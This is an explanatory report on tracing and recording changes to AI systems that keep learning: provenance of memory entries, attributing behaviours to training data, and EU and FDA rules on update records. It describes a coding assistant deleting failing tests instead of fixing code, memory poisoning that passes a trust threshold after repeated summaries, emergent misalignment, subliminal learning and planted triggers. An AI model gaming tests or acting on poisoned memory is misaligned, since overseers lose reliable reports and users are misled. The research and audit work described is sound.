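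The system adds little delay. Writing an entry took 214 microseconds and verifying one took 82, while a call to a large model usually takes between a tenth of a second and a second. These times exclude the weighting of parents. The fastest weighting method gives full weight to everything in the context window, so it marks some harmless summaries as untrusted. A more selective method uses another language model to score each parent, which adds a model call for every entry.

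MemLineage's biggest weakness is that, by default, it treats an entry with no recorded parent as trusted. In a test with the parent left out, it let the action through. A stricter setting blocked the action, but it would also block a legitimate reminder the user wrote directly, since that has no parent either.

Repeated summarising causes a similar problem. In one scripted series, the weight started at 0.9 and fell by 30 percent with each new summary. By the fifth it was 0.9 × 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.22. This was below the threshold of 0.3, so the fifth summary counted as trusted even though the text had come from outside.

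### Does the source support the entry?

An entry can link to the right conversation and still misreport it. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memory entries that software wrote from two public collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium. Each entry cited the passages it was supposed to be based on.

DerivAudit splits a memory entry into the claims that must all be true for the entry to be true. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move, of the job, and that the job was the reason for the move. Two language models labeled each claim separately, and another settled their disagreements. On a sample, human reviewers agreed with the labels 96 percent of the time.

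The models judged every entry twice, first with only the passages it cited and then with up to 12 more that a keyword search had found in the earlier conversation. If an entry failed the first time but passed the second, it was true to the conversation but its citations were incomplete. If it failed both times, the conversation probably did not support it, though the search could have missed a supporting passage.

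| Result | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Citations insufficient | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of those entries that the wider history supported | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| All entries supported by citations alone | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| All entries supported with the wider history | 79.5% | 77.0% |

A company that deleted every entry with insufficient citations would therefore lose more sound entries than unsound ones. But between 17 and 21 percent of all entries remained unsupported even when checked against the wider history.

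Some of the unsupported entries combined true facts wrongly. In one conversation, Tim said he was learning the violin and, separately, that he had been playing the piano again for about four months. The assistant stored that Tim had been learning the violin for about four months. This entry passed when checked against its citations, and only the wider history exposed the mistake. A parent link would have led an investigator to the right conversation, but the investigator would still have had to read it to find the error.

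An automatic check before saving could serve as the approver in the update record, but it may not be reliable. Liu and Zhao tried three language models in this role on 391 of the entries. Depending on the model and the method, the check let through between 59 and 90 percent of the unsupported ones. Giving the models more history helped them keep sound entries but did not reliably help them reject unsound ones. Asking for more detailed checks could make a model reject sound entries. When Liu and Zhao added four true statements for the model Gemma to verify alongside each sound entry, the share of sound entries it accepted fell from 93.3 to 2.6 percent.

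Entries also changed as models rewrote them. In entries written by Gemma, errors about when something happened rose from 8.4 percent at first writing to 69.7 percent by the fourth round of merging. Confusion between plans and things that had already happened rose from 15.8 to 78.1 percent. The mix of entries also changed between rounds, so merging may not account for the whole increase. Still, the increase is a good reason to rebuild a summary from the original conversations instead of from the previous summary.

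### What existing systems record

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, recommends that every entry include the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, how the agent transformed that evidence, its confidence and the history of changes. It also recommends that systems distinguish what a user said from what the assistant inferred. A preference the assistant guessed from two purchases should not look the same as one the customer stated.

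Most memory systems fall well short of tracing entries to their origins. Wang and colleagues rated seven systems, including Mem0, MemGPT and A-MEM, and found limited support for this. All seven can write and retrieve entries, but none fully supports handling conflicts between entries or checking entries against their evidence. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, without an independent second rater.

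A small pilot by Ding and colleagues suggests that memory systems can perform worse when they store only extracted facts instead of the full text of events. The researchers tested systems on 15 duties, such as recording a deletion or blocking an instruction from an untrusted source. Systems that stored the full text met 7. A system modelled on Mem0, which stored only extracted facts, met 4, and a local installation of Mem0 itself met 3. Extraction had turned structured fields, such as the trust level, into ordinary sentences or dropped them. A program written to follow the rules met all 15, so the duties were achievable. The pilot covered only nine situations and one configuration of Mem0.

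Repair gets even less attention than tracing. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey include any form of rollback, and none reports how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

A memory's effect can also change while its text stays the same. Some systems give each entry a retrieval weight, which affects how readily the software brings it up, and adjust the weight according to how useful the entry proves. If the shop's assistant stops mentioning a customer's nut allergy when it recommends a café, the entry may still be there with a lower weight, and a log of changes to the text would not show the difference.

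Saidi (2026), in *MutMem*, records these adjustments. Each good outcome adds 1 to an entry's score *s* and each bad one subtracts 1, and by default the weight *w* then changes as follows, within limits of 0.1 and 3:

$$w' = w\, e^{0.2\tanh(s)}$$

A single good outcome raises an entry's weight from 1 to about 1.16. The software signs a record of the old weight, the new weight and the evidence, and chains it to the previous record. In 20 measured changes, this took about 4.9 milliseconds and 966 bytes per change. If an entry is suspected of being planted, the system labels it instead of deleting it, and later evidence can reverse the label without erasing it. An auditor can then see who or what changed an entry's influence and when.

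## Can a behaviour stored in the weights be traced to one update?

A person can read and delete a memory entry, but nobody can identify the numbers in the weights that make a chatbot mention goblins. Investigators instead have to compare different versions of the model or train new ones.

Tracing a behaviour can mean finding the update that introduced it or the data in that update that caused it. A developer that has kept its checkpoints can often identify the update. Identifying the data is harder, and sometimes no particular data caused the behaviour.

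### Halving the search

Suppose a company releases a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor does, and after 30 days its coding assistant has started deleting failing tests instead of fixing the code. The company has 144 checkpoints to search. Staff first check number 72. If it deletes failing tests, the behaviour began in the first half of the month; otherwise, it began in the second. They then check the middle of the remaining half, and keep halving the range until they find the update where the behaviour began. This takes at most eight checks for the month, or 11 for a year of such updates.

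Searching the saved checkpoints for the update that produced a habit works if the habit appears once and stays. If the assistant picked it up on day 4, lost it on day 12 and regained it on day 20, the checkpoint from day 15 won't show the habit. The search will then lead to day 20, and nobody will examine day 4. If the habit grew gradually, the search finds only the point where the habit crossed the threshold the testers chose.

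Rare behaviours cause a different problem. Suppose harmful answers rise from 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the total. In 1,000 answers, a tester expects one before the change and three after it, and could easily see two each time. A standard formula gives the number of answers *n* to collect from each checkpoint:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. In a two-sided test, the 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The formula gives about 7,800 answers per checkpoint.

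Even that is too few for a whole search, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If four of the eight checkpoints tested have the behaviour, the chance of detecting it in all four is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41 percent. Reducing both kinds of error to 1 percent takes about 24,000 answers per checkpoint and more than 200,000 for the search, and a person or another model has to grade them all.

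The search takes far fewer answers if the testers know which requests tend to bring out the behaviour. If the rate on those requests rises from 10 to 30 percent, about 60 answers per checkpoint are enough at the original error rates.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) shows that tracing a behaviour to a stage of training can depend on which requests a tester uses. It concerns OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from several stages of training. One stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. After that stage, the model complied with many harmful requests that it had refused before, but only if the request included an instruction about format. For example, it complied when asked for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor, but without the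 word limit it refused both before and after DPO. A tester who used only plain harmful requests would have wrongly ruled out the DPO stage as the cause.

Two neighbouring checkpoints differ only by the update between them. If testers give both the same requests under the same settings and their behaviour reliably differs, that is good evidence that the update caused the change. But an update includes data, a reward rule and training settings, and the comparison doesn't show which of these was responsible.

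### Training again without the suspect data

The most direct way to test whether suspect data led to a behaviour is to go back to the checkpoint before the update and repeat the training without that data, keeping everything else the same. If the new model lacks the behaviour, the data made a difference. Researchers call this a counterfactual test because it produces the model the company would have had without the data.

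Goodfire's researchers ranked the 378,000 answer pairs used for DPO on OLMo 2 by how likely each was to have caused the model's harmful compliance, then removed the top 30,000 and retrained. Harmful answers fell by 63 percent. Many of the suspect pairs seemed to have the wrong answer marked as better. Swapping the labels instead of removing the pairs reduced harmful answers by 78 percent but slightly worsened performance in mathematics.

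Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, which recorded which model wrote each one. The researchers got the biggest reduction in harmful answers, 84 percent, by removing everything the four worst models had written. An update record that names the source of each batch would allow the same kind of test, and testing 20 sources is far more practical than testing 378,000 pairs.

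One retraining run is rarely enough to trace a behaviour to one update, because training involves chance. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small model three times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices. A planted behaviour appeared in 100, 40 and 70 percent of test answers. Someone who had removed some data between the first and second runs could have mistaken this chance variation for a large effect of the removal.

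In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models for each set of data they removed, varying the starting values and the order of the examples. That is practical for a small round of fine-tuning but not for a large model's full training. Researchers also need to suspect particular data before they retrain, because removing 378,000 pairs one at a time would take 378,000 runs.

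### Estimating influence without retraining

Data attribution methods try to predict the result of retraining. The best known use influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to study how much a single observation affects an estimate. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

$$I(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z)$$

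The symbols have these meanings:

- *z* is a training example, and *z′* is the answer under investigation.
- *θ\** stands for the model's final weights.
- *L* is the loss, which is high when the model finds a text unlikely.
- ∇<sub>*θ*</sub>*L* is the gradient, a list showing how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The raised ⊤ means that the formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.
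- *H* is the Hessian, a table of how each gradient entry changes as each weight changes. Its inverse, *H*<sup>−1</sup>, corrects for the fact that the model is more sensitive to some changes than to others.

The score is positive if training on *z* moves the weights in a direction that makes *z′* more likely. Removing *z* should then make the answer less likely. A score near zero means that *z* had little effect, and a negative score means that training on *z* made the answer less likely.

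The formula assumes that training continued until the loss reached a minimum, but developers usually stop training language models well before that. It is also impossible to compute in full for a large model, because the Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 7 billion rows and columns, or 4.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries.

Researchers therefore use approximations. The simplest ignores the Hessian and measures how closely the two gradients align. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC approximate the Hessian from much smaller tables for each part of the model.

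In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid the approximation by working backwards through every step of the original training. They tested the method by repeatedly fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, leaving out a random 1 percent of the examples each time. MAGIC's predictions of the model's loss correlated at 0.97 with the actual loss, while older methods did no better than guessing.

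MAGIC also suits an investigation because it predicts how a specific model would have turned out with different data. Most methods predict the average over many possible training runs, which is less useful to someone harmed by the model the company released.

The exact method needs records of the data order and every random choice, because both have to stay the same when training is rerun. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes the underlying technique, which saves some training states and recreates the rest as needed. For a run of 10,000 steps, one setting would keep about 40 states at a time and run the training five times in total.

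In practice, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, for each answer investigated. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed for many answers by tracing combinations of them together and estimating the individual scores. Their language model had only 92 million weights.

Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions became less accurate when they removed up to 20 percent of the data. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of removing each example, and that sum can be badly wrong when examples reinforce or replace one another. The test also measured the loss on exam questions, not a habit such as flattery.

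### Looking for a resemblance

Other methods search for training data that resemble the behaviour. They need less computation and are often useful for choosing which data to investigate, but a resemblance doesn't show that the model learned the behaviour from those data.

The simplest method is text matching. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of training tokens for exact passages from a model's answer. A match shows that the passage was in the training data, but the model could have produced the same words without it, particularly if they are common.

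A small edit can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source was 30 to 45 points below a rival method's, because each new name broke up the match.

A language model can act as a judge, reading every training example and scoring how well it fits the behaviour. This catches examples with similar meanings but different wording. A probe instead compares activity inside the model under study. Goodfire's researchers measured how that activity differed between complying with a harmful request and refusing it, then looked for training pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differed in the same way.

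Running the probe over the whole dataset took 12 hours on one H100 AI processor and cost about $30. A gradient-based method took 128 hours and cost about $320, and the judge cost $500. The probe also gave the largest reduction overall, though the other two methods did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in speed. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions and 57 with the simplest probe. The influence functions also responded to irrelevant details. When one model advised violent revenge in an answer that mentioned identity checks and speech laws, the method pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. The researchers got more relevant results by calculating each example's influence on an "evil" direction inside the model rather than on the wording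 of one answer.

The simplest probe failed on some data, though, including mathematics problems with deliberate mistakes. These problems had made a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, but the probe missed them because it searched for data that resembled the bad behaviour.

### How often do the methods find the right data?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on data whose effect they had checked by retraining. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test questions that the model trained on all the data got right and the second model got wrong. They then counted how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed set.

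The best method scored 86 percent for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30 percent for words such as "himself", where an ordinary keyword search scored 100 percent. For facts, the best results were 35 percent on one collection of texts and 26 percent on Wikipedia.

Many of the wrong sentences were still related to the answer. On Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top results mentioned only one half of a fact, such as Paris without France, and 19 percent mentioned both. The experiments took 1,730 hours of processor time, including failed runs, for models much smaller than commercial ones. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misidentified data could lead to "unwarranted blame".

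Nautiyal's experiment is closer to Composer's training, because the model learned from rewards for its own answers. Nautiyal taught it to reply to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first with ten examples and then with a bonus reward. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the answers that had earned the bonus cut the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect, so the bonus answers helped cause the behaviour.

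At first, attribution methods seemed to find those answers at more than four times the rate expected by chance. But a ranking by gradient size alone, with no information about "QZXBT", did almost as well. Both mostly distinguished the training steps that changed the weights from those that didn't. When Nautiyal scored each answer separately, the results changed from one run to the next, and even between two sets of answers from the same model. An investigator with only one training run could therefore have blamed the wrong answers with some confidence.

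Rosser and Lee report the most discouraging results in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They first planted 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice among 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers, meaning broadly harmful ones, 18.7 percent of the time. They then retrained after removing half the data, which they selected in several ways. A language model acting as judge found nearly all the bad advice, and removing it brought the rate down to zero. Selecting with a probe brought the rate down to 2.7 percent, but EK-FAC only brought it down to 12.2 percent, hardly better than the 13.9 percent from removing examples at random.

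Rosser and Lee then studied seven habits that a model had picked up from ordinary training data, such as presenting both sides of an argument or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10 percent of the data most suspected of causing a habit generally reduced it no more than removing 10 percent at random, whichever method had chosen the data. The exception was refusal of harmful requests. They used a small sample of the original data and trained only a set of added weights, so the full training might give different results.

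Goodfire's successful case also involved refusal, so the two results are compatible. Goodfire's method may not work as well for flattery or a verbal tic.

| Method | What a positive result shows | Reported or calculated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing neighbouring checkpoints | The update as a whole caused the change | About 7,800 answers per checkpoint to tell 0.1% from 0.3% |
| Retraining without some data | Those data made a difference, given everything else in training | 12 runs per test (Paulo and colleagues) |
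| Exact influence | A prediction of what retraining would show, accurate for small removals | 3–5 times the cost of training, per answer (Ilyas and Engstrom) |
| Approximate influence | A rough prediction that needs checking by retraining | 1,161 seconds per 1,000 examples, after preparing the Hessian (Kowal and colleagues) |
| Probe | The data resemble the behaviour in the model's internal activity | 57 seconds per 1,000 examples (Kowal and colleagues) |
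| Language model as judge | The data resemble the behaviour in meaning | $500 for 378,000 pairs (Goodfire) |
| Text matching | The same words were in the training data | A fast search of an index |

A company can reasonably start with a method that takes little compute, then retrain without the data it flags. Kowal and colleagues did this with a real collection of conversations. A model trained only on the 5 percent that their simplest probe ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on everything, and its harmfulness score was 0.8 instead of 2.3. The evidence that the selected conversations were safer comes from the retraining rather than the probe.

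### Why there may be no single cause

Training data often contain many examples that teach much the same thing. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the advice barely changed that figure, and removing the most influential fifth lowered it only to about 40 percent. Training on just a random 5 percent of the advice produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it.

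A random fifth of the examples would seem to have had no effect under the removal test, although a much smaller group could have caused the damage alone. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out the removed data as a cause, because the remaining data may have been enough to produce the same behaviour. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a company can't assume that a list of harmful examples from one model will apply to the next.

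The opposite error occurs when updates work together. Suppose two updates each leave the rate of some bad behaviour at 1 percent when applied alone, but together raise it to 21 percent. Removing either one lowers the rate by 20 points, so each seems responsible for the whole increase.

Earlier training can matter as much as the update. In one of Nautiyal's runs, the model still gave the planted reply about 65 percent of the time after every answer that had earned the bonus was removed, because the ten initial examples had already taught it the link. Rosser and Lee found that training only on coding problems brought out most of the same habits as training on varied conversations. They suspect the model had learned these habits as part of a general assistant character, which almost any assistant training would bring out. A behaviour can therefore first appear after an update that contained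 nothing to teach it.

A behaviour can also be unrelated in subject to the data that caused it. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on insecure code can turn hostile and even claim that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A search of the training data for such claims would have found only code. OpenAI could trace its models' mentions of goblins more easily because the word itself was in the training answers.

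In subliminal learning, a model can pick up a behaviour from data that give no visible sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, told a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent.

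The effect also occurred with harmful traits. A misaligned model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only the correct ones that showed no sign of misalignment. A model trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers about 8 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for models trained on solutions from aligned models.

When the researchers put the number sequences in a model's prompt instead of training on them, its preferences didn't change. A language model acting as judge would therefore probably not flag such data, and a keyword search certainly wouldn't. Training transferred the preferences only when the two models had the same base model or closely matched ones, which is common when a company trains a new version on answers from an old one.

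Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a popular technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If that is right, the risk is smaller for updates that adjust all the weights, as Composer's do. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations examine where data and models come from. A log of which model produced each batch would at least give an investigator a lead when the text shows no trace of the behaviour.

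### What the log adds

Suppose the furniture shop in the example finds that its assistant now pushes store credit on customers who want refunds. The switch from version 7.3 of the weights to version 7.4 on the morning of 10 March is one possible cause, judging by the dates in the log.

But the complaints may have started that day because a sale had just ended and more people wanted refunds. To find out, staff need the two checkpoints themselves, so they can give both versions the same refund requests with the same prompt. If 7.3 pushes store credit in 10 percent of its answers and 7.4 in 30 percent, the update made a difference that the sale can't explain.

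The staff may then suspect the 900 conversations in the batch that mention store credit. The training took two and a half hours, so 12 runs with those conversations and 12 without would take 60 hours on the same machines. If the rate falls back to 10 percent without them, those conversations were a cause, although they might have had no effect on a different starting checkpoint. If the rate stays at 30 percent, the staff know only that the rest of the batch was enough to raise it. They could then change reward rule 12 and train again.

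The shop can run these tests only if it kept the checkpoint, the conversations, the reward rule and the training settings. The log can show whether it kept the right ones. The record should also include the data order and the random seed, because the exact influence method needs both. If the shop has deleted the files, its log can still narrow the list of possible causes of the behaviour, but can't confirm any of them.

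Even complete files can't recreate the whole history of a model that learns from its users because, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, a system's outputs affect the inputs it receives later. Without the update of 10 March, customers would have had different conversations on 11 March, and the shop would have trained the next version on those. The shop can't observe those conversations. It can test what one update did to one checkpoint, but it partly has to guess what the assistant would be like today without that update.

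## Which laws already require records of changes to a learning system?

The EU's AI Act, the US rules for medical devices and a UN regulation on vehicle software each require companies to record some details of updates, but none requires them to record the source, time and approver of every update. The UN regulation comes closest because it requires carmakers to document each software update separately.

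### Who the AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act's main record-keeping duties cover only high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or identifying people by their faces. They also include AI in products, such as lifts and medical devices, that already need safety checks under the laws listed in Annex I. The invented furniture shop's assistant and coding assistants like Composer don't fall into either group.

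These duties do not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that relies on this exemption will want a dated list of its changes to show that none was significant, but the Act does not require it to document changes until the exemption has lapsed.

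### Event logs

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and retrains it every Sunday on the choices recruiters made during the week. This is a high-risk use, so the European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires the software to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people spot situations that could create a risk or lead to a "substantial modification", and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer.

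This is mostly an operation log, a record of what the system did. A log that omitted the Sunday retraining might fall short, since retraining could lead to a substantial modification, but Article 12 does not mention updates. It prescribes fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. For that use, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Those people check individual identifications and have no role in approving changes to the system.

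The amended AI Act requires providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) to keep whichever of these logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's edition of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Six months is short for an investigation. An applicant whom the software ranked last in January might not hear until September that others had the same experience, and by then a company that kept only the minimum would have deleted January's log.

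### Documentation of changes

The technical documentation comes closer to an update log. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists what it must contain, and several items bear on updates:

- the version of the system and its relation to earlier versions
- where relevant, the provenance of the training data and how the provider obtained and selected it
- any changes the provider has planned in advance, and how the system will keep meeting the requirements as they happen
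- test logs, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons", including for planned changes
- the "relevant changes" that the provider makes during the system's life

Annex IV does require a source, a date and a signature, but they need not belong to the same update. It requires only a general description of the datasets' provenance, so "decisions by recruiters at client companies" might be enough, without identifying the batch behind a particular Sunday's version. The signature is on a test report, and the person who signs it may not be the one who decided to release the model. Annex IV also does not define which changes are "relevant". A provider could decide in good faith that an edit to a system prompt was too minor to include, but the GPT-4o and Grok cases show how much such an edit can matter.

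Article 17 partly fills the gap. It requires providers to have written procedures for managing modifications and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. A regulator could therefore find out whose job it was to approve releases. Finding out who approved a particular version, and on what evidence, would depend on the procedures the company had written.

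Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, much longer than the event logs, but the period starts when the system goes on the market. If a provider makes a planned update nine years after that date, the Act, read literally, would let it discard the documents on that update one year later.

### Changes fixed in advance

Under the Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. A change made after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

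Article 43(4) makes an exception to this rule for systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. Without this exception, continual learning would be nearly impossible, since any retraining might affect compliance.

The provider of the hiring software could, for example, describe the weekly retraining before the first sale. It could promise to release a new version only if its recommendations matched those of an expert panel on at least 80 percent of test applications and the rates at which it recommended men and women were within five percentage points of each other. A year of weekly updates within those limits would need no new assessment. Offering the same software for promotion decisions would require one, because the purpose would have changed. Releasing a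 version outside the limits would also require one if that version affected compliance.

The limits work like the standing release rule that A. Mensah adopted at the furniture shop, but the Act does not clearly require a separate entry for each of the 52 versions. The requirement for signed test reports also covers planned changes, which could mean 52 signed reports or one report on the retraining procedure. A provider would presumably prefer to write one. The difference matters a good deal to an investigator, because a report on the procedure would describe what was supposed to happen each Sunday, not what actually happened.

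For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body. For these systems, *Annex VII* requires the provider to tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. Someone outside the company must therefore approve the change, and the provider must keep the documents on approved changes for the same ten years. The provider alone decides on updates too small to affect compliance.

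Deployers also learn of changes planned in advance, because the instructions for use must describe them. A company that buys the hiring software would therefore know that it retrains every week, but that requirement doesn't entitle the company to a notice each time. If a deployer makes a substantial modification itself, Article 25 treats the deployer as the provider from then on, with the provider's record-keeping duties.

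### Feedback loops and monitoring

Recruiters tend to interview the people the software ranks highly. When the provider retrains the software on the recruiters' choices, it partly learns from its own earlier rankings, and a small bias against one group could grow from week to week. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate such feedback loops or reduce the risk as far as possible, and to deal with any that remain.

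The duty concerns design, so a provider could meet it without keeping update records. But compliance would be much easier to check with records of where the training data came from. If each training example included the software's ranking of the applicant, the provider could count how many of the week's decisions had simply followed the ranking and give those less weight.

Providers must also monitor the system after sale. *Article 72* requires them to collect, document and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and *Recital 155* gives the risks of systems that keep learning as one reason. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan. Good monitoring data could show the hiring company that women's scores began to fall in May, but the company would still need the versions and their dates to find out which Sunday's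 update was responsible. The template would be a sensible place to ask for them.

The Act gives authorities the power to demand records. National authorities can request a provider's documentation and logs. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, supervises many of the systems whose provider also built the general-purpose model underneath. For these, the 2026 amendment lets it enter business premises, copy records, ask staff for explanations and order a company to keep any data and documents it considers necessary. Such an authority comes close to Bovens's idea of a forum that can question a company and impose consequences. It can stop a company from deleting an update log, but if the company never kept one, the inspectors will have to rely on what the staff remember. (Compensation for an injured person is a matter for other law, mainly the Product Liability Directive.)

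### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are covered by separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Providers must keep up-to-date technical documentation that describes the model's training and includes evaluation results. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can comply. Providers who sign its transparency chapter commit to updating the documentation when relevant facts change, including for new versions of a model, and to keeping the old documentation for ten years after the model's release.

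Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A provider submits a report to the AI Office explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and must update it when something such as further training, new tools or a serious incident materially undermines that explanation. If the provider is making such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before release. It must also update the reports for its own most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each updated report contains a changelog with a version number, the date, and how and why the report changed.

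The changelog therefore records changes to the report, and a developer could update the model many times between two entries. A developer that retrained its model every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, would produce about 870 versions in six months. If none of those updates was material, a single updated report might be enough for all of them.

Abraham and Bucknall point out that the Act and the Code both rely on terms such as "material" without clearly defining when a change requires disclosure or a new evaluation. They also note that current rules apply mainly to the model's weights, while many changes after release affect the system prompt, the filters or the routing of requests. The Code takes some account of these changes, since it mentions new tools. But a provider has to act only if it judges a change to be material, and few providers would judge a one-line prompt edit that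 way.

Another threshold determines when a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026), the Commission's guidelines set it at one-third of the computing used to train the original model. Suppose the furniture shop fine-tunes a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its 18,240 daily conversations, at 1,000 tokens each, come to about 18 million tokens. If each token takes as much computing in fine-tuning as it did in the original training, the shop would reach the threshold after about 750 years of daily updates.

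Afdideh and colleagues cite the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the management scholar Matthias Holweg, who object that the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts in the weights, takes hardly any computing but can alter behaviour substantially. The experiments with insecure code also support this objection, since they needed only a small round of fine-tuning.

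### Plans for changing a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk medical software before sale. A manufacturer normally needs another review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress created an exception for changes made under a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises it, changes that follow the plan need no further submission.

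The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, including how it will collect data, retrain the model, measure performance and deliver the update. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the modified device with the original, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how the changes might add up or interfere with one another.

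Take an invented program that flags suspected bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain up to four times a year on scans from additional hospitals and scanner models. Adults only; same purpose |
| Modification protocol | Three radiologists label each new scan. Test on 1,000 reserved scans, 400 of them with bleeding. Release only if the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for detection is at least 92%, and false alarms are no more than 10% |
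| Impact assessment | Main risk: better results on new scanners could hide worse results on old ones. Remedy: report each scanner model separately, and compare every version with the one the FDA reviewed |

The lower limit allows for the chance that a version did well by luck. If a version detects a share *p* of the *n* scans with bleeding, the limit is approximately

$$p - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

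The spring version detects 380 of the 400, or 95 percent, with a lower limit of 92.9 percent. If its false alarms are also within the allowed limit, it passes, and the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. The summer version detects 372, or 93 percent, but fails because its lower limit is 90.5 percent, below the required 92. The manufacturer has to record the failure and keep the version out of use. The AI Act doesn't clearly require that much for a rejected candidate.

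Suppose the manufacturer then wants the program to flag skull fractures too. That change is outside the plan, so the ordinary rules apply. The manufacturer must judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or whether it is a major change to the device's intended use. Detecting a new condition would almost certainly require a new submission. Adding fractures to the authorised plan would generally need FDA review as well. For a trivial change, such as a different font in the report, the manufacturer could document its reasoning and go ahead.

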